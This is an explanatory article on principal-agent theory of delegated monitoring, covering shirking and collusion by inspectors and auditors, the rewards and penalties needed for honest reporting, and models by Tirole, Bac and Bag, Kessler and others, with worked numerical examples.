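# Shirking and collusion by supervisors in delegated monitoring

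## What do shirking and collusion mean, and why do they look alike?

Delegated monitoring is an arrangement in which one party hires a second to watch a third. Shareholders rely on auditors to examine company accounts, governments send inspectors into factories and restaurant kitchens, manufacturers pay engineers to check what other employees make, and outside testers search AI models for dangerous capabilities. Economists analyse these arrangements with principal-agent theory, the study of how one party can get another to act in its interest without seeing everything the other does. The principal wants the monitoring done, the supervisor does it for pay, and the agent is the party being watched.

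Suppose an environmental agency (the principal) sends an inspector (the supervisor) to find out whether the operator of a chemical plant (the agent) is discharging untreated waste into a river. The agency needs the inspector because it cannot see the discharge itself, but it cannot see the inspector at work either. It sees only her report, whether she spends the day drawing water from every outfall or spends an hour in the site office and drives home.

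Shirking means that a supervisor puts less effort into monitoring than the principal paid for, when the principal cannot verify that effort. Collusion means an agreement between supervisor and agent, usually with a side payment, to hide information from the principal. A side payment is anything of value that passes between the two outside the official contract. It can be cash, or something much harder to prosecute, such as a job at the agent's plant three years later.

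Principals often hire supervisors despite these risks because they lack the time or skill to monitor agents themselves. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, a theoretical paper, finds that delegation benefits the principal even when the principal could monitor exactly as well as the supervisor. Delegation lets the principal regulate incentives better and commit to wages that would otherwise not be credible. In that model, it remains the best choice even when the supervisor and agent can collude.

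How much the inspector can lie depends on the kind of evidence she has. She can hide hard evidence, such as a sealed water sample with a laboratory's certificate, but she cannot forge it. She can both hide and invent soft information, such as her impression that the night shift is careless. An inspector with only hard evidence therefore cannot frame an innocent operator and can mislead only by withholding what she found. This distinction can determine whether collusion matters. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who monitors how hard an agent works, and found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information. Collusion does cost the principal in other models, where the supervisor monitors something other than effort.

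Two terms concern money. Limited liability is a ceiling on what the supervisor can lose. The agency can withhold the inspector's wage or dismiss her, but it cannot collect a ten-million-dollar fine from someone who owns a car and half a house. Rent is pay above what is needed to cover the supervisor's costs, including the cost of her effort. The two go together, since a principal who cannot threaten large losses has to offer rewards instead, and rewards large enough to change behaviour tend to leave the supervisor with rent. (How large they must be is a matter of the payment formulas.)

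### Four causes of a clean report

In a clean report, the inspector says she found no violation. The agency that receives it faces four possibilities: the plant was in order, the inspector searched diligently but missed a violation, she did not look, or she found a violation and hid it.

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, gives DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as one of the two most cited in accounting research. DeAngelo defined it as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This equals the chance of discovery times the chance of reporting a discovery. Shirking lowers the first factor and collusion lowers the second. Suppose one inspector barely looks, finds 20% of violations and reports them all, while another looks hard, finds 80%, and takes bribes to keep quiet about three out of every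 four she finds. Both report 20% of the violations that exist. If the second inspector's choice of which violations to hide is unrelated to anything the agency can see, the agency can't tell the two apart from their reports, however many it collects.

A record of whether an inspection took place would help a little, because a list of findings alone does not distinguish a clean audit from no audit. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) separates the two in a model where the firm and the inspector both observe whether an audit occurs. If there is no audit, the firm learns something about the inspector, but nobody learns anything about the firm's conduct. A clean audit is evidence about both the inspector and the firm's conduct, but it does not prove compliance, because the audit can miss a violation.

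Not every missed inspection is shirking. In Lukyanov's model, an inspector may be willing to audit but lack the access or administrative means. If an unconstrained inspector would audit more often than a constrained one, even at low effort, each missed audit makes it more likely that the inspector is constrained. After enough missed audits, the firm expects weak enforcement even if an unconstrained inspector would be trying as hard as possible. Under the model's conditions, a firm that is not committed to compliance then violates. Reprimanding constrained inspectors for laziness would not give them the access or means they lack.

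### A worked example

Suppose the chance that a plant has a violation before anyone inspects it is v = 20%, and the chance that a diligent search finds an existing violation is d = 80%. A shirker, who only glances around, finds 20% of violations, and a colluder reports none. No inspector accuses an innocent plant, because evidence of a violation can't be fabricated.

By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation after a diligent inspector's clean report is v(1 − d) divided by v(1 − d) + (1 − v), which is the share of her clean reports that are missed violations. With v = 20% and d = 80%, this is 0.04 / 0.84, or 4.8%. The shirker's d is 20%, so the chance is 0.16 / 0.96, or 16.7%. For the colluder it is 20%, the same as before the report.

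| Inspector | Violations reported | Inspections that end in a clean report | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 80% | 84% | 4.8% |
| Shirking | 20% | 96% | 16.7% |
| Colluding | 0% | 100% | 20% |

A clean report can therefore be quite informative or worthless, depending on the type of inspector who wrote it. The agency doesn't know the inspector's type, and the report barely helps it find out. Suppose half of its inspectors are diligent, a quarter shirk and a quarter collude. After one clean report, the chance that its author is diligent falls only from 50% to 46%, because violations are uncommon and all three types file clean reports most of the time.

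A longer record is more informative, but only up to a point. If an inspector returns ten clean reports in a row from ten unrelated plants, the chance that she is diligent drops to about 17%, while the chances of shirking and collusion rise to 33% and 50%. The agency then has good reason to suspect her but little basis for saying whether she is shirking or colluding. These figures also assume that a colluding inspector never reports a violation. A more careful one, who took payment to hide three of every four violations she found and reported the rest, would leave the same record as a shirker.

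### What an exposed violation reveals

The agency sometimes learns the truth later, when fish die downstream or a former employee talks. This example assumes that such exposure is equally likely whoever inspected the plant. Suppose 100 plants with violations are divided among the inspectors in the same proportions. The diligent inspectors visit 50 of them and miss 10 violations. The shirkers visit 25 and miss 20. The colluders visit 25 and report none. Of the 55 unreported violations, 18% are due to bad luck, 36% to shirking and 45% to collusion.

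An agency that dismissed the inspector after every exposure would therefore dismiss a diligent one almost one time in five. It would also overestimate the harm done by misconduct. Even if every inspector had been honest and diligent, 20 of the 100 violations would still have slipped through, which is more than a third of the 55.

Punishing by outcome does discriminate between inspectors. A diligent inspector leaves a violation unreported in 4% of inspections, a shirker in 16% and a colluder in 20%. If the agency fines inspectors each time such a violation is exposed, it will fine shirkers four times as often as diligent inspectors, and colluders five times as often. But diligent inspectors will still be fined sometimes, and will want extra pay for the risk.

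The comparison also assumes that everyone visits similar plants. If the shirker works in a district where only 2% of plants are in violation, she leaves a violation unreported in 1.6% of inspections, a better record than the diligent inspector has in the dirtier district. Auditing has the same difficulty, because the initial quality of a client's accounts confounds measures based on outcomes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, established by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspects auditors' work directly. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, values its findings as a measure because its inspectors, who are experienced former auditors, ask only whether the audit team fulfilled its role. The initial quality of the accounts does not confound their answer, but the inspections require someone qualified to go through the work.

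### Tirole's model, in which the supervisor always looks

Much of the economic theory of collusion in hierarchies builds on Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he published as a journal article in 1986. The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, and only the agent produces anything. The agent chooses how hard to work and dislikes both work and risk. The principal sees an outcome that depends on both the agent's effort and chance. The supervisor has additional information about that effort and reports on it to the principal.

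His running example is a workshop where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer draws a sample of fixed size, counts the faulty parts and reports the count. She can understate it, but she may be unable to overstate it, because the worker could challenge her to show the faulty parts. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

Suppose first that the principal can observe every payment anyone makes. The principal can then pay the engineer a flat wage whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. The principal can also cut the worker's pay as the count of faulty parts rises. The engineer's information costs the principal no more than her going wage.

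The scheme fails if the worker and the engineer can make hidden payments to each other. Each reported fault costs the worker money but doesn't affect the engineer's wage, so he can offer her part of what he saves when she reports a low count, and both gain. Changing the engineer's wage doesn't solve the problem, because the pair will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and then split it. If the principal pays them more for a low count, they can always report a low count. If he pays them more for a high count, the worker has no reason to avoid making bad parts. In this example, the principal cannot buy the information at any price and does best not to hire an engineer.

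Tirole is clear that this is an extreme case, which depends on the principal seeing nothing except delivery. If a sign of quality appears later, the principal can tie the engineer's pay to it. A supervisor who did not mind risk could also take on the whole gain or loss from the agent's work, which would leave her no reason to cover for him. Few inspectors could accept such a contract, and limited liability would rule it out for most of those who could.

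Tirole also argues that hidden payments are mostly not money, because a bribe, unlike most favours, is evidence. Foremen who protect their workers have less trouble on the shop floor. Defense contractors hire the civil servants who dealt with them, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Such bargains are implicit and depend on long acquaintance, so Tirole sees an advantage in moving supervisors around. His evidence comes from sociology, earlier work on defense procurement and what he calls casual observation. It is stronger on whether these favours exist than on how much they distort reports. He adds that visible collusion may understate the problem, because organisations that expect biased reports stop asking for them and adopt impersonal rules instead.

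The model makes a large simplification by taking the supervisor's effort as given. The engineer always draws her sample, so "nobody looked" is ruled out as one of the four causes of a clean report, and concealment is the only thing that can go wrong. Tirole noted that several earlier economists had made the opposite choice, with supervisors who decided how hard to look and then reported honestly. He regarded the two approaches as complementary, and applied both to the question of why publicly owned firms might be less efficient than private ones. The officials who oversee them might put in less effort because they have no stake in the result, or they might see the waste and tolerate it in return for employees' votes, freedom from strikes and later jobs. An outsider who saw only the inefficient firm could not tell which explanation was right. Tirole leaned towards collusion because it was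 not clear to him that public overseers worked less hard, though he called his evidence fairly casual.

### When effort becomes a choice

The flat wage fails if drawing the sample takes any effort. It kept Tirole's engineer honest because she had no stake in the report, but without a stake she also has no reason to draw the sample.

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models shirking without collusion. The auditor always reports truthfully but chooses an effort β, which is also the chance of detecting a bad project. Half of all projects are bad. Effort costs the auditor kβ²/2, where k determines how quickly that cost rises. If the auditor issues a clean opinion on a bad project, someone checks and discovers the error with probability a, and the auditor then loses an amount L. The auditor's best choice is β = aL/(2k). If a is zero, the auditor makes no effort, and a clean opinion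 leaves the chance of a bad project unchanged at 50%. The penalty depends on the outcome rather than on effort, so it can fall on an auditor who worked as hard as the incentives called for but was unlucky.

Tirole also suggested that letting supervisors choose their effort could make cover-ups more tempting. If a supervisor chooses how closely to supervise before the agent acts, reporting the agent's misconduct means admitting that she supervised too loosely to prevent it. His example is a colonel reporting on his own regiment. An inspector in charge of one plant all year has a similar reason to keep quiet, even without a bribe, if she discovers in December a leak that began in March. Tirole expected the effect to vanish if the supervisor chooses her effort after the agent has acted. He left this as a conjecture for further study.

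There is also a kind of collusion that can occur only when the supervisor's effort can vary. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a cost of supervision to Tirole's model and distinguishes the usual agreement to misrepresent what the supervisor found from an advance agreement in which the agent pays her to stop monitoring. An inspector who accepts an advance agreement has no findings to hide, and her behavior at the plant looks the same as a shirker's. A check on her effort alone could show that she did not inspect the plant without showing that the operator had paid her not to.

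## What must a supervisor be paid to look hard and report what turns up?

An inspector who chooses how hard to look needs a reward that depends on what she finds. Once she finds a violation, the plant's operator will pay for her silence, so the agency's reward must also exceed his bribe. In *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control*, Bac and Bag (2005) study both problems in one model, and a simplified version shows how large the reward must be.

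In the model, a government official, the agent, grants licences. He can tell which applicants are unqualified and should refuse them, but they will pay him for a licence, and every licence they get does lasting harm. A supervisor can make the effort to check whether he took bribes. He chooses how many bribes to take and she chooses whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice. She finds evidence only if she checks, and her chance of finding it rises with the number of bribes. She can then report the evidence, or destroy it in return for a payment from the official.

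An outside source, which Bac and Bag call the media, can also expose bribery. The media cost the principal nothing, nobody can bribe them, and they uncover bribery with a fixed probability. The principal can therefore reward the supervisor for reporting bribery and penalise her if the media expose bribery that she did not report. The penalties in the model are nonmonetary, such as dismissal, demotion or prison, so the principal collects no money from them.

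### The effort condition

In the chemical plant example, the inspector looks for a single violation that either exists or doesn't, rather than a number of bribes. Let v be the chance of a violation, d the chance that effort finds it, c the cost of that effort to the inspector, r her reward for a reported find, and a the chance that an unreported violation comes to light later. The operator suffers a penalty P if the agency learns of the violation from anyone. The inspector suffers a penalty S if an outsider exposes a violation that she left unreported. She receives a wage w whatever happens.

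If she looks and reports honestly, she expects

w + v·d·r − v·(1 − d)·a·S − c.

The term v·d·r is her reward multiplied by the chance that there is a violation and she finds it. The next term is the penalty she risks when she looks and misses. If she doesn't look, she saves c but gets no reward and risks the penalty on every violation, so she expects

w − v·a·S.

Looking pays at least as well as not looking if the first expression is at least as large as the second. The wage cancels, and rearranging what remains gives the effort condition:

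**v·d·(r + a·S) ≥ c.**

A find is worth r + a·S to the inspector, because it earns her the reward r and removes the expected penalty a·S. She will look only if that value, multiplied by the chance of a find, at least covers the cost of looking. Her wage isn't part of this condition, so raising it gives her no reason to look harder unless she would lose her job if exposed. In that case, S includes the lost wages.

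### The reporting condition

Suppose the supervisor has looked and found a violation. If she reports it, the operator loses P for certain. If she hides it, he loses P only if an outsider exposes it, which happens with probability a. Her silence therefore saves him (1 − a)·P on average, so he will pay at most that much for it.

The inspector gives up r by staying silent and takes on an expected penalty of a·S. She will refuse every bribe the operator is willing to pay if r + a·S is at least (1 − a)·P. Moving a·S to the other side gives the reporting condition:

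**r ≥ (1 − a)·P − a·S.**

The two conditions set minimums for the same sum, r + a·S. The supervisor will look hard only if it is at least c/(v·d), and will report honestly only if it is at least (1 − a)·P. The agency has to meet the higher minimum. The first rises when looking costs more or violations are rarer, and the second rises with the operator's penalty.

The reporting condition assumes that a dollar the operator pays is worth a dollar to the inspector. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, assume that hidden transfers waste money, so a supervisor who takes one dollar from an agent receives only 1/k of it, with k above one. If k is 2, the largest bribe is worth half as much to her, and the minimum payment for honest reporting falls by half. Tirole points out that hidden payments are mostly favours, and a favour such as a job offer three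 years from now may cost the operator more than it is worth to the inspector.

### A running example

Let v = 20%, d = 50%, c = 1, a = 10%, P = 100 and S = 0, with money in thousands of dollars. A diligent search now finds only half of all violations, and an inspection turns up a violation 10% of the time.

The effort condition is 0.1 × r ≥ 1, so r must be at least 10. The reporting condition requires r to be at least 0.9 × 100, or 90. If the agency offered 10, the inspector would have enough reason to look, but any bribe between 10 and 90 would leave both her and the operator better off than an honest report. To get both the search and an honest report, the agency has to offer 90. The inspector then expects 0.1 × 90 = 9 for work that costs her 1, so 8 of it is rent.

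The inspector can keep the rent because her liability is limited. The wage affects neither condition, so an agency that could charge her 8 for the post would recover the whole rent without changing her behaviour. Bac and Bag rule this out by assuming that wages cannot be negative. Few inspectors could pay such a fee anyway, particularly since nine inspections in ten bring no reward.

The rent disappears if the operator has little to lose. With P = 8, honest reporting requires a reward of only 7.2, while effort still requires 10. The agency pays 10, the inspector expects to earn 1 for work that costs 1, and preventing collusion costs nothing extra. With the example's other values unchanged, this holds for any P up to about 11.

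If P is again 100 but violations have become rare, with v = 2%, honest reporting still requires a reward of 90, because the operator's gain from silence doesn't depend on how common violations are. But only one inspection in a hundred now finds a violation, so effort requires a reward of 100. If the agency left the reward at 90, the inspector would expect 0.9 for work that costs her 1, and she would stop looking. Successful deterrence therefore weakens the inspector's incentive to look, and a reward of 90 is no longer enough once v falls below about 2.2%.

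| Case | Reward needed for effort | Reward needed for honest reporting | Expected reward per inspection | Left for the inspector after effort and expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 20%, P = 100, S = 0 | 10 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
| v = 20%, P = 8, S = 0 | 10 | 7.2 | 1 | 0 |
| v = 2%, P = 100, S = 0 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| v = 20%, P = 100, S = 100 | 0 | 80 | 8 | 6 |

Other models have the same pattern. Bac and Kucuksenel found that when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information, the pay that keeps the supervisor honest is also enough to make her look, so the principal can ignore the separate condition for inducing effort.

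### What a penalty on the supervisor costs

The last row of the table adds a penalty of 100 for the inspector when an outsider exposes a violation she left unreported. With a = 10%, the expected penalty is 10 per unreported violation, so the rewards needed for effort and for honest reporting each fall by 10.

The penalty also falls on a diligent inspector who misses a violation. She leaves a violation unreported in 10% of inspections, and outsiders expose a tenth of those, so she expects to lose 1 per inspection. An inspector who never looks expects to lose 2, and the difference motivates her to look. If the agency relied on the penalty alone, an honest inspector would need a wage of 2 to take the job, 1 to cover her effort and 1 to cover her expected penalties. A reward of 10 with no penalty would get the same search for an average of 1 per inspection.

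This is why Bac and Bag set the supervisor's penalty, S, at zero when she is incorruptible. The result depends on their assumption that penalties are nonmonetary. If S were a fine, the agency would get back on average what it had to add to the wage, whereas nobody gets anything back when an inspector loses her career over a violation she honestly missed.

When a supervisor might take bribes, a penalty can save the agency money, because the reporting condition can already leave her with rent that the penalty reduces. In the running example, raising the penalty S from 0 to 100 and cutting the reward from 90 to 80 saves the agency 1 per inspection and still leaves the inspector with a rent of 6. The agency could continue until S reached 400 and the reward fell to 50. It would then still pay her an expected 5 per inspection for effort that costs her 1, but she would only just accept the job because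 she would expect to lose the other 4 in penalties.

Bac and Bag's collusion-proof scheme follows this logic when the cheapest reward that makes an honest supervisor look is too small to stop a dishonest one from taking a bribe to stay silent. The principal sets the reward and penalties so that the reporting condition only just holds, then replaces rewards with penalties until the supervisor has no rent left or her penalty reaches the legal maximum. If the maximum were 100 in the running example, the agency would have to stop there and leave her the rent of 6.

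The principal can also reduce the agent's penalty, since an agent with less to lose offers smaller bribes. Bac and Bag show that the scheme must penalise the supervisor, keep the agent's penalty below the maximum, or do both, but they find no general rule for which to use first. Either change makes the scheme more expensive than it would be with an honest supervisor. They also argue that letting the supervisor take the bribes can be cheaper.

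### When the agent responds

In the full model, the official takes more bribes when his penalty falls. He keeps taking them until the income from one more bribe equals the increase in his expected penalty. The running example leaves out this response because it holds v fixed, so cutting P from 100 to 8 appears to prevent collusion with no drawback.

Suppose an official earns 9 from each bribe and plenty of unqualified people apply. The media expose bribery 10% of the time, and a supervisor who looks has a k²/100 chance of finding it if he has taken k bribes. If the penalty for bribery is 100, he does best to take five bribes, and a supervisor who looks catches him 25% of the time. If the penalty is 125, he takes four, and she catches him 16% of the time. If looking costs her 1 and she faces no penalty herself, raising his penalty from 100 to 125 raises the reward for finding bribery that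 makes looking worthwhile from 4 to 6.25.

A harsher penalty on the official therefore makes the supervisor harder to motivate, but motivating her need not cost the principal more. If the supervisor is honest, the reward rises exactly as fast as finds become rarer, so the principal's expected payment stays equal to the cost of the supervisor's effort. Bac and Bag conclude that in this case the principal should set the official's penalty at the maximum. The harsher penalty reduces the supervisor's effort only when the reward doesn't rise enough to offset the rarer finds. If she stops looking, the official has no reason to limit his bribe-taking, and if he takes any bribes, he takes one from every unqualified applicant.

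The rewards also depend on hard evidence. In Bac and Bag's model, only unqualified applicants pay bribes, so proof of a bribe is proof of wrongdoing, and the supervisor cannot invent that proof. If the plant inspector could invent violations and earned 90 for each report, she could threaten to report an innocent operator, who would pay up to 100 to stop her. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) analyse this danger and conclude that rewards meant to prevent bribery create incentives for extortion. They argue that the fight against corruption should start by making information hard.

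### Why delegate at all?

An agency that pays a supervisor 9 for work that costs 1 might consider doing the inspection itself. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) gives two reasons to hire a supervisor instead. The argument assumes that whoever monitors sees the result privately and that the principal cannot commit in advance to monitoring.

One reason to delegate inspection is to make a promised bonus believable. Suppose a factory owner promises a worker a bonus of 50 if an inspection shows good work, and inspects the work himself. If the work is good, the owner can save 50 by saying that he found nothing. The worker expects this, so the promise doesn't motivate him. If the owner instead hires a supervisor and pays her 5 for evidence of good work, she has a reason to produce it, and the worker can believe in the bonus. Açıkgöz (2018) gives this explanation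 in a master's thesis, *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, and Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, also describes delegation as a commitment to reveal evidence.

The other reason is that an owner who monitors for himself has only the worker's contract to motivate both himself and the worker. The worker's pay has to make him work and make the owner want to check. These aims conflict, because the owner gains little from checking if he is confident that the worker is working, and the worker has little reason to work if he knows the owner won't check. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, finds that this tension is worse when the principal receives additional information before verifying. A supervisor has her own contract, so the owner can adjust her incentive to look without changing the worker's incentive to work.

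Collusion between the supervisor and the worker limits the rewards the principal can use, which weakens the commitment advantage. The advantage of having two contracts remains, and in the 1997 model it is enough to keep delegation profitable. The case for delegating would be weaker for an agency that could commit to a schedule of inspections and publish the raw results.

The owner and the supervisor might collude as well. In the bonus example, the owner saves 55 if the supervisor hides evidence of good work, while the supervisor loses only 5, so the owner can pay her to hide it. Açıkgöz's solution is to pay the worker as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when she proves that output was high, so the owner gains nothing by hiding good news. The worker then loses money only if the supervisor proves that output was low, and she needs a reward large enough to stop the worker from buying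 her silence.

Suppose high effort costs the worker 10 and produces high output 80% of the time, and monitoring succeeds half the time. In Açıkgöz's model, the worker earns 25 unless the supervisor proves that output was low, and the supervisor must earn 25 for that proof. She obtains it in 10% of inspections, so her expected pay is 2.5, which covers a monitoring cost of up to 2.5. If high effort produced high output 95% of the time, her expected pay would be only about 0.5, and she would need additional pay to cover a monitoring cost of 1.

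### When collusion adds no cost

Kessler finds that collusion adds no cost when the supervisor has hard evidence of effort, and this holds whatever kind of penalty the agent faces. *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler 1997), an earlier version of the analysis, adds that the principal's expected return does not depend on how much information the supervisor collects. If monitoring is precise enough, the principal does as well as if it could see the agent's effort directly, even though neither the agent nor the supervisor can afford large fines.

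A worker has no reason to bribe a supervisor to hide evidence of shirking if he is paid only when she proves that he worked. Suppose effort costs him 10 and half the time she can prove whether he worked. The principal pays him 20 if she proves that he did and nothing otherwise. If he works, his expected pay is 10, which covers his effort, and he wants her to report what she found. If he shirks, he gets nothing whether she reports it or stays silent. If she could find proof only a quarter of the time, the principal would pay him 40 for proof that he worked, and his expected pay would still be 10.

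Bac and Bag also assume hard evidence, but their supervisor can prove only that the official took bribes, not that he refused them. The principal therefore has to control the official by threatening a penalty, and a threatened official will pay the supervisor to hide the proof. A supervisor who can prove both good and bad conduct is also easier to motivate, because the principal can reward her for either kind of proof, and she will have something to find however rare violations become.

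Kessler concludes that monitoring what the agent does is strictly better than auditing what he privately knows, such as his ability. Açıkgöz likewise finds that monitoring effort is more efficient than monitoring output, which depends partly on luck.

In Kessler's analysis, collusion becomes costly if the supervisor and agent can falsify evidence. But Baliga shows in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* that hiring a supervisor can still be profitable when her information concerns the agent's cost of production and all three parties can collude. The principal asks both the supervisor and the agent for a report, and pays the agent less if the reports disagree.

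Many inspectors are nevertheless more like Bac and Bag's supervisor, who cannot prove good conduct. An inspector can use a water sample to prove that a plant discharged waste, but not to prove that it never did.

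## Does stamping out bribes make supervisors stop looking?

An inspector who hopes to be bribed to hide violations has a reason to look for them. Suppose the agency in the running example offers a reward of 5, half of what the effort condition requires. An inspector who never takes bribes expects 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from work that costs her 1, so she doesn't look. A corrupt inspector will look, because she can charge the operator up to 90 for hiding a violation and so expects up to 0.1 × 90 = 9 from the same work.

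An operator in violation expects to lose more under the corrupt inspector than under an honest one who never leaves the site office. The corrupt inspector has a 50% chance of finding the violation. If she finds it, the bribe of 90 and the remaining risk of exposure cost him 100 in all, as much as he would lose if she reported him. If she finds nothing, he expects to lose 10. His overall expected loss is therefore 55, compared with 10 under the honest inspector.

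An agency that drove out bribery and left the reward at 5 would therefore give operators less reason to comply than before. Raising the reward to 10 would solve the problem, because an honest inspector would then look and a violator would again expect to lose 55. This would cost the agency an average of 1 per inspection.

### Why a harsher penalty for corruption can raise pollution

In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied how to pay a corruptible inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. They found that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

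Bardhan (1997) explains how this happens in a survey of research on corruption. The regulator pays the inspector a percentage of the factory's fines. It penalises her if it discovers she underreported pollution, and it charges the factory extra for bribing her. The factory decides how much to pollute and the inspector decides how hard to monitor, each without knowing the other's choice. If she finds pollution, they bargain over a bribe.

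A slightly higher penalty on the inspector doesn't stop the bribery. She asks for a larger bribe and the factory pays it, but the increase covers only part of her added risk. Finding pollution is therefore worth less to her, so she monitors less, and the factory may then pollute more.

Suppose the inspector and operator in the running example split the gain from a deal equally. With a reward of 5, she wants at least 5 for her silence and he will pay up to 90, so they settle on 47.5. If she also faces an expected penalty of 70 for taking a bribe (the penalty times the chance that the agency discovers the deal), she wants at least 75. The bribe rises to 82.5, and she keeps 12.5 after the expected penalty. Looking then earns her 1.25 on average, which still covers her cost of 1. If the expected penalty rises to 80, the bribe rises to 87.5, but she keeps only 7.5. Looking now earns her 0.75 on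 average, so she stops.

| Arrangement | Inspector's expected gain from looking, before her cost of 1 | Does she look? | Violator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe of 90, reward of 5 | 9 | Yes | 55 |
| Equal split, reward of 5 | 4.75 | Yes | 33.75 |
| Equal split, reward of 5, expected penalty of 70 for taking a bribe | 1.25 | Yes | 51.25 |
| Equal split, reward of 5, expected penalty of 80 for taking a bribe | 0.75 | No | 10 |
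| No bribery, reward of 5 | 0.5 | No | 10 |
| No bribery, reward of 10 | 1 | Yes | 55 |

The harsher penalty helps at first by making the inspector's silence more expensive for the operator. His expected loss rises from 33.75 to 51.25 as long as she keeps looking, but falls to 10 once she stops. She also stops taking bribes, since she has nothing to sell, so an agency that judged its campaign by the number of bribes would count this as a success. His expected loss drops suddenly here because the inspector either looks or doesn't, whereas in Mookherjee and Png's model she can adjust her effort by degrees.

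A higher reward has the opposite effect. It too raises the bribe, because the inspector gives up more by staying silent, but she keeps the increase. According to Bardhan, she then monitors harder and the factory pollutes less. Lower pollution gives her less to find, which weakens her incentive somewhat, but pollution still falls overall.

Bardhan also describes making bribes smaller by penalising the factory more for paying them and the inspector less for taking them. This doesn't protect the inspector's effort in the running example. An expected penalty of 70 on the operator for paying a bribe would cut the bribe to 12.5, and the inspector would keep all of it, the same amount she keeps when the penalty falls on her.

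The official reward keeps the supervisor looking, however harsh the penalty for bribery. If the agency offers 10, a find is always worth at least 10 to her, because she can report it whenever a bribe would leave her with less.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that society should wipe out corruption, because bribery is an inefficient way of encouraging the inspector to monitor. Bardhan adds that a small increase in the reward or the penalty is not enough. The increase has to be large enough that the inspector demands a bigger bribe than the factory is willing to pay.

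In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) say Mookherjee and Png reached their conclusion because they assumed that fines have no upper limit. A regulator with unlimited fines can make any bribe unprofitable and still use the reward to motivate effort. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) cite Mookherjee and Png among papers showing that allowing bribery may be optimal. That is hard to reconcile with Mookherjee and Png's summary, although in their model bribery can support effort when the reward is too low.

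### Deals that fall through

If every bribe succeeds, the agency never receives a report, so it may do better if some deals fail. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that collusion between a regulator and a firm can benefit the government because the regulator monitors harder to improve her chance of a profitable side deal, which may then fail.

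Suppose half of all attempted deals fail in the running example, and the inspector reports the violation whenever one does. With a reward of 5 and a bribe of 90, she expects 0.1 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5) = 4.75 from looking, so she looks. She finds half of all violations and reports half of those, so the agency learns of a quarter of them. An honest inspector with the same reward would not look, so the agency would learn of no violations from her.

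Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why a deal might fail even when both sides could gain from it. First, a restaurant owner might refuse to pay an inspector who has found a health violation, because she could take his money and then threaten to report him anyway. She could reassure him by handing over the evidence, or by building a reputation for keeping her word. Second, the two might misjudge each other. An inspector who overestimates the owner's wealth may insist on more than he will pay.

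Che makes a similar argument about the revolving door, in which regulators later take jobs at the firms they regulated. Tirole treated such jobs as a hidden payment for leniency. In Che's analysis, a regulator who wants one may be more aggressive, to show the firm how well she knows the industry. The skills she acquires to attract an employer may also make her a better regulator. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether firms hire regulators for their ability or in return for favours.

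### A scheme that pays supervisors with bribes

Bac and Bag show that a principal can gain by letting bribes replace the supervisor's reward altogether, which goes further than tolerating some bribery. They call this arrangement the bounty hunter mechanism.

In their model, the official who sells licences pays the supervisor to destroy her evidence against him. She has all the bargaining power, so she charges the most he is willing to pay. As with the plant's operator, this payment and the remaining risk of exposure add up to the penalty he would have faced if she had reported him. He therefore takes as many bribes from applicants as he would under an honest supervisor who looked, if the penalty is the same. The principal gets the same deterrence without paying for the supervisor's effort.

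The principal sets the supervisor's own penalty, S, at zero. A supervisor who intends to hide whatever she finds would risk a positive penalty whether she looks or not, so it would give her no reason to look. It would only make the job less attractive and might force the principal to pay her a wage.

The agency in the running example would pay nothing under this scheme. An honest inspector would cost it 1 per inspection for the same deterrence. Paying a corruptible inspector enough to report honestly would cost 9, or 5 if the agency could raise S to 400. Bac and Bag conclude that when preventing collusion is costly, the principal should hire a dishonest supervisor rather than an honest one.

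The result depends on the model's penalties being nonmonetary, so the principal receives nothing when it imposes them. When the official bribes the supervisor to avoid a penalty, the bribe pays the supervisor for monitoring.

A supervisor who bargains badly might not earn enough from bribes to make looking worthwhile. Bac and Bag propose offering her an official reward that the principal never expects to pay. If the agency offered 89 for a reported violation, the inspector would refuse any bribe below 89, and the operator would still pay up to 90. The bribe would therefore be between 89 and 90, and the agency would pay nothing. If the agency offered 90, she would report the violation, and the agency would pay an average of 9 per inspection. The scheme works only if the bribe deals go through, since the agency would have to pay 89 for each one that failed.

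### Where the scheme fails

A bribe can't be worth more than the punishment it avoids. If the operator's penalty were only 8, he would pay at most 7.2 for silence, and the inspector would expect to earn 0.72 in bribes from looking. If the penalty were 100 but only 2% of plants were in violation, she would expect 0.9. Bribes would not cover her cost of 1 in either case.

The principal might then do better to lower the agent's penalty. In the earlier example, the official earns 9 from each applicant's bribe. Suppose checking on him costs the supervisor 20 and the maximum penalty is 125. If he expects her to check, he takes four bribes, and she has a 16% chance of catching him. He would pay her up to 112.5 for silence, so she expects 18 and doesn't check. If the principal cuts his penalty to 100, he takes five bribes and her chance of catching him rises to 25%. He now pays only 90 for silence,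 but she expects 22.5, so she checks. The principal saves the 20 it would have cost to motivate her with an official reward, but bears the harm from one more undeserved licence. Bac and Bag warn that this remedy isn't always available, because a lower penalty also reduces the payment for silence.

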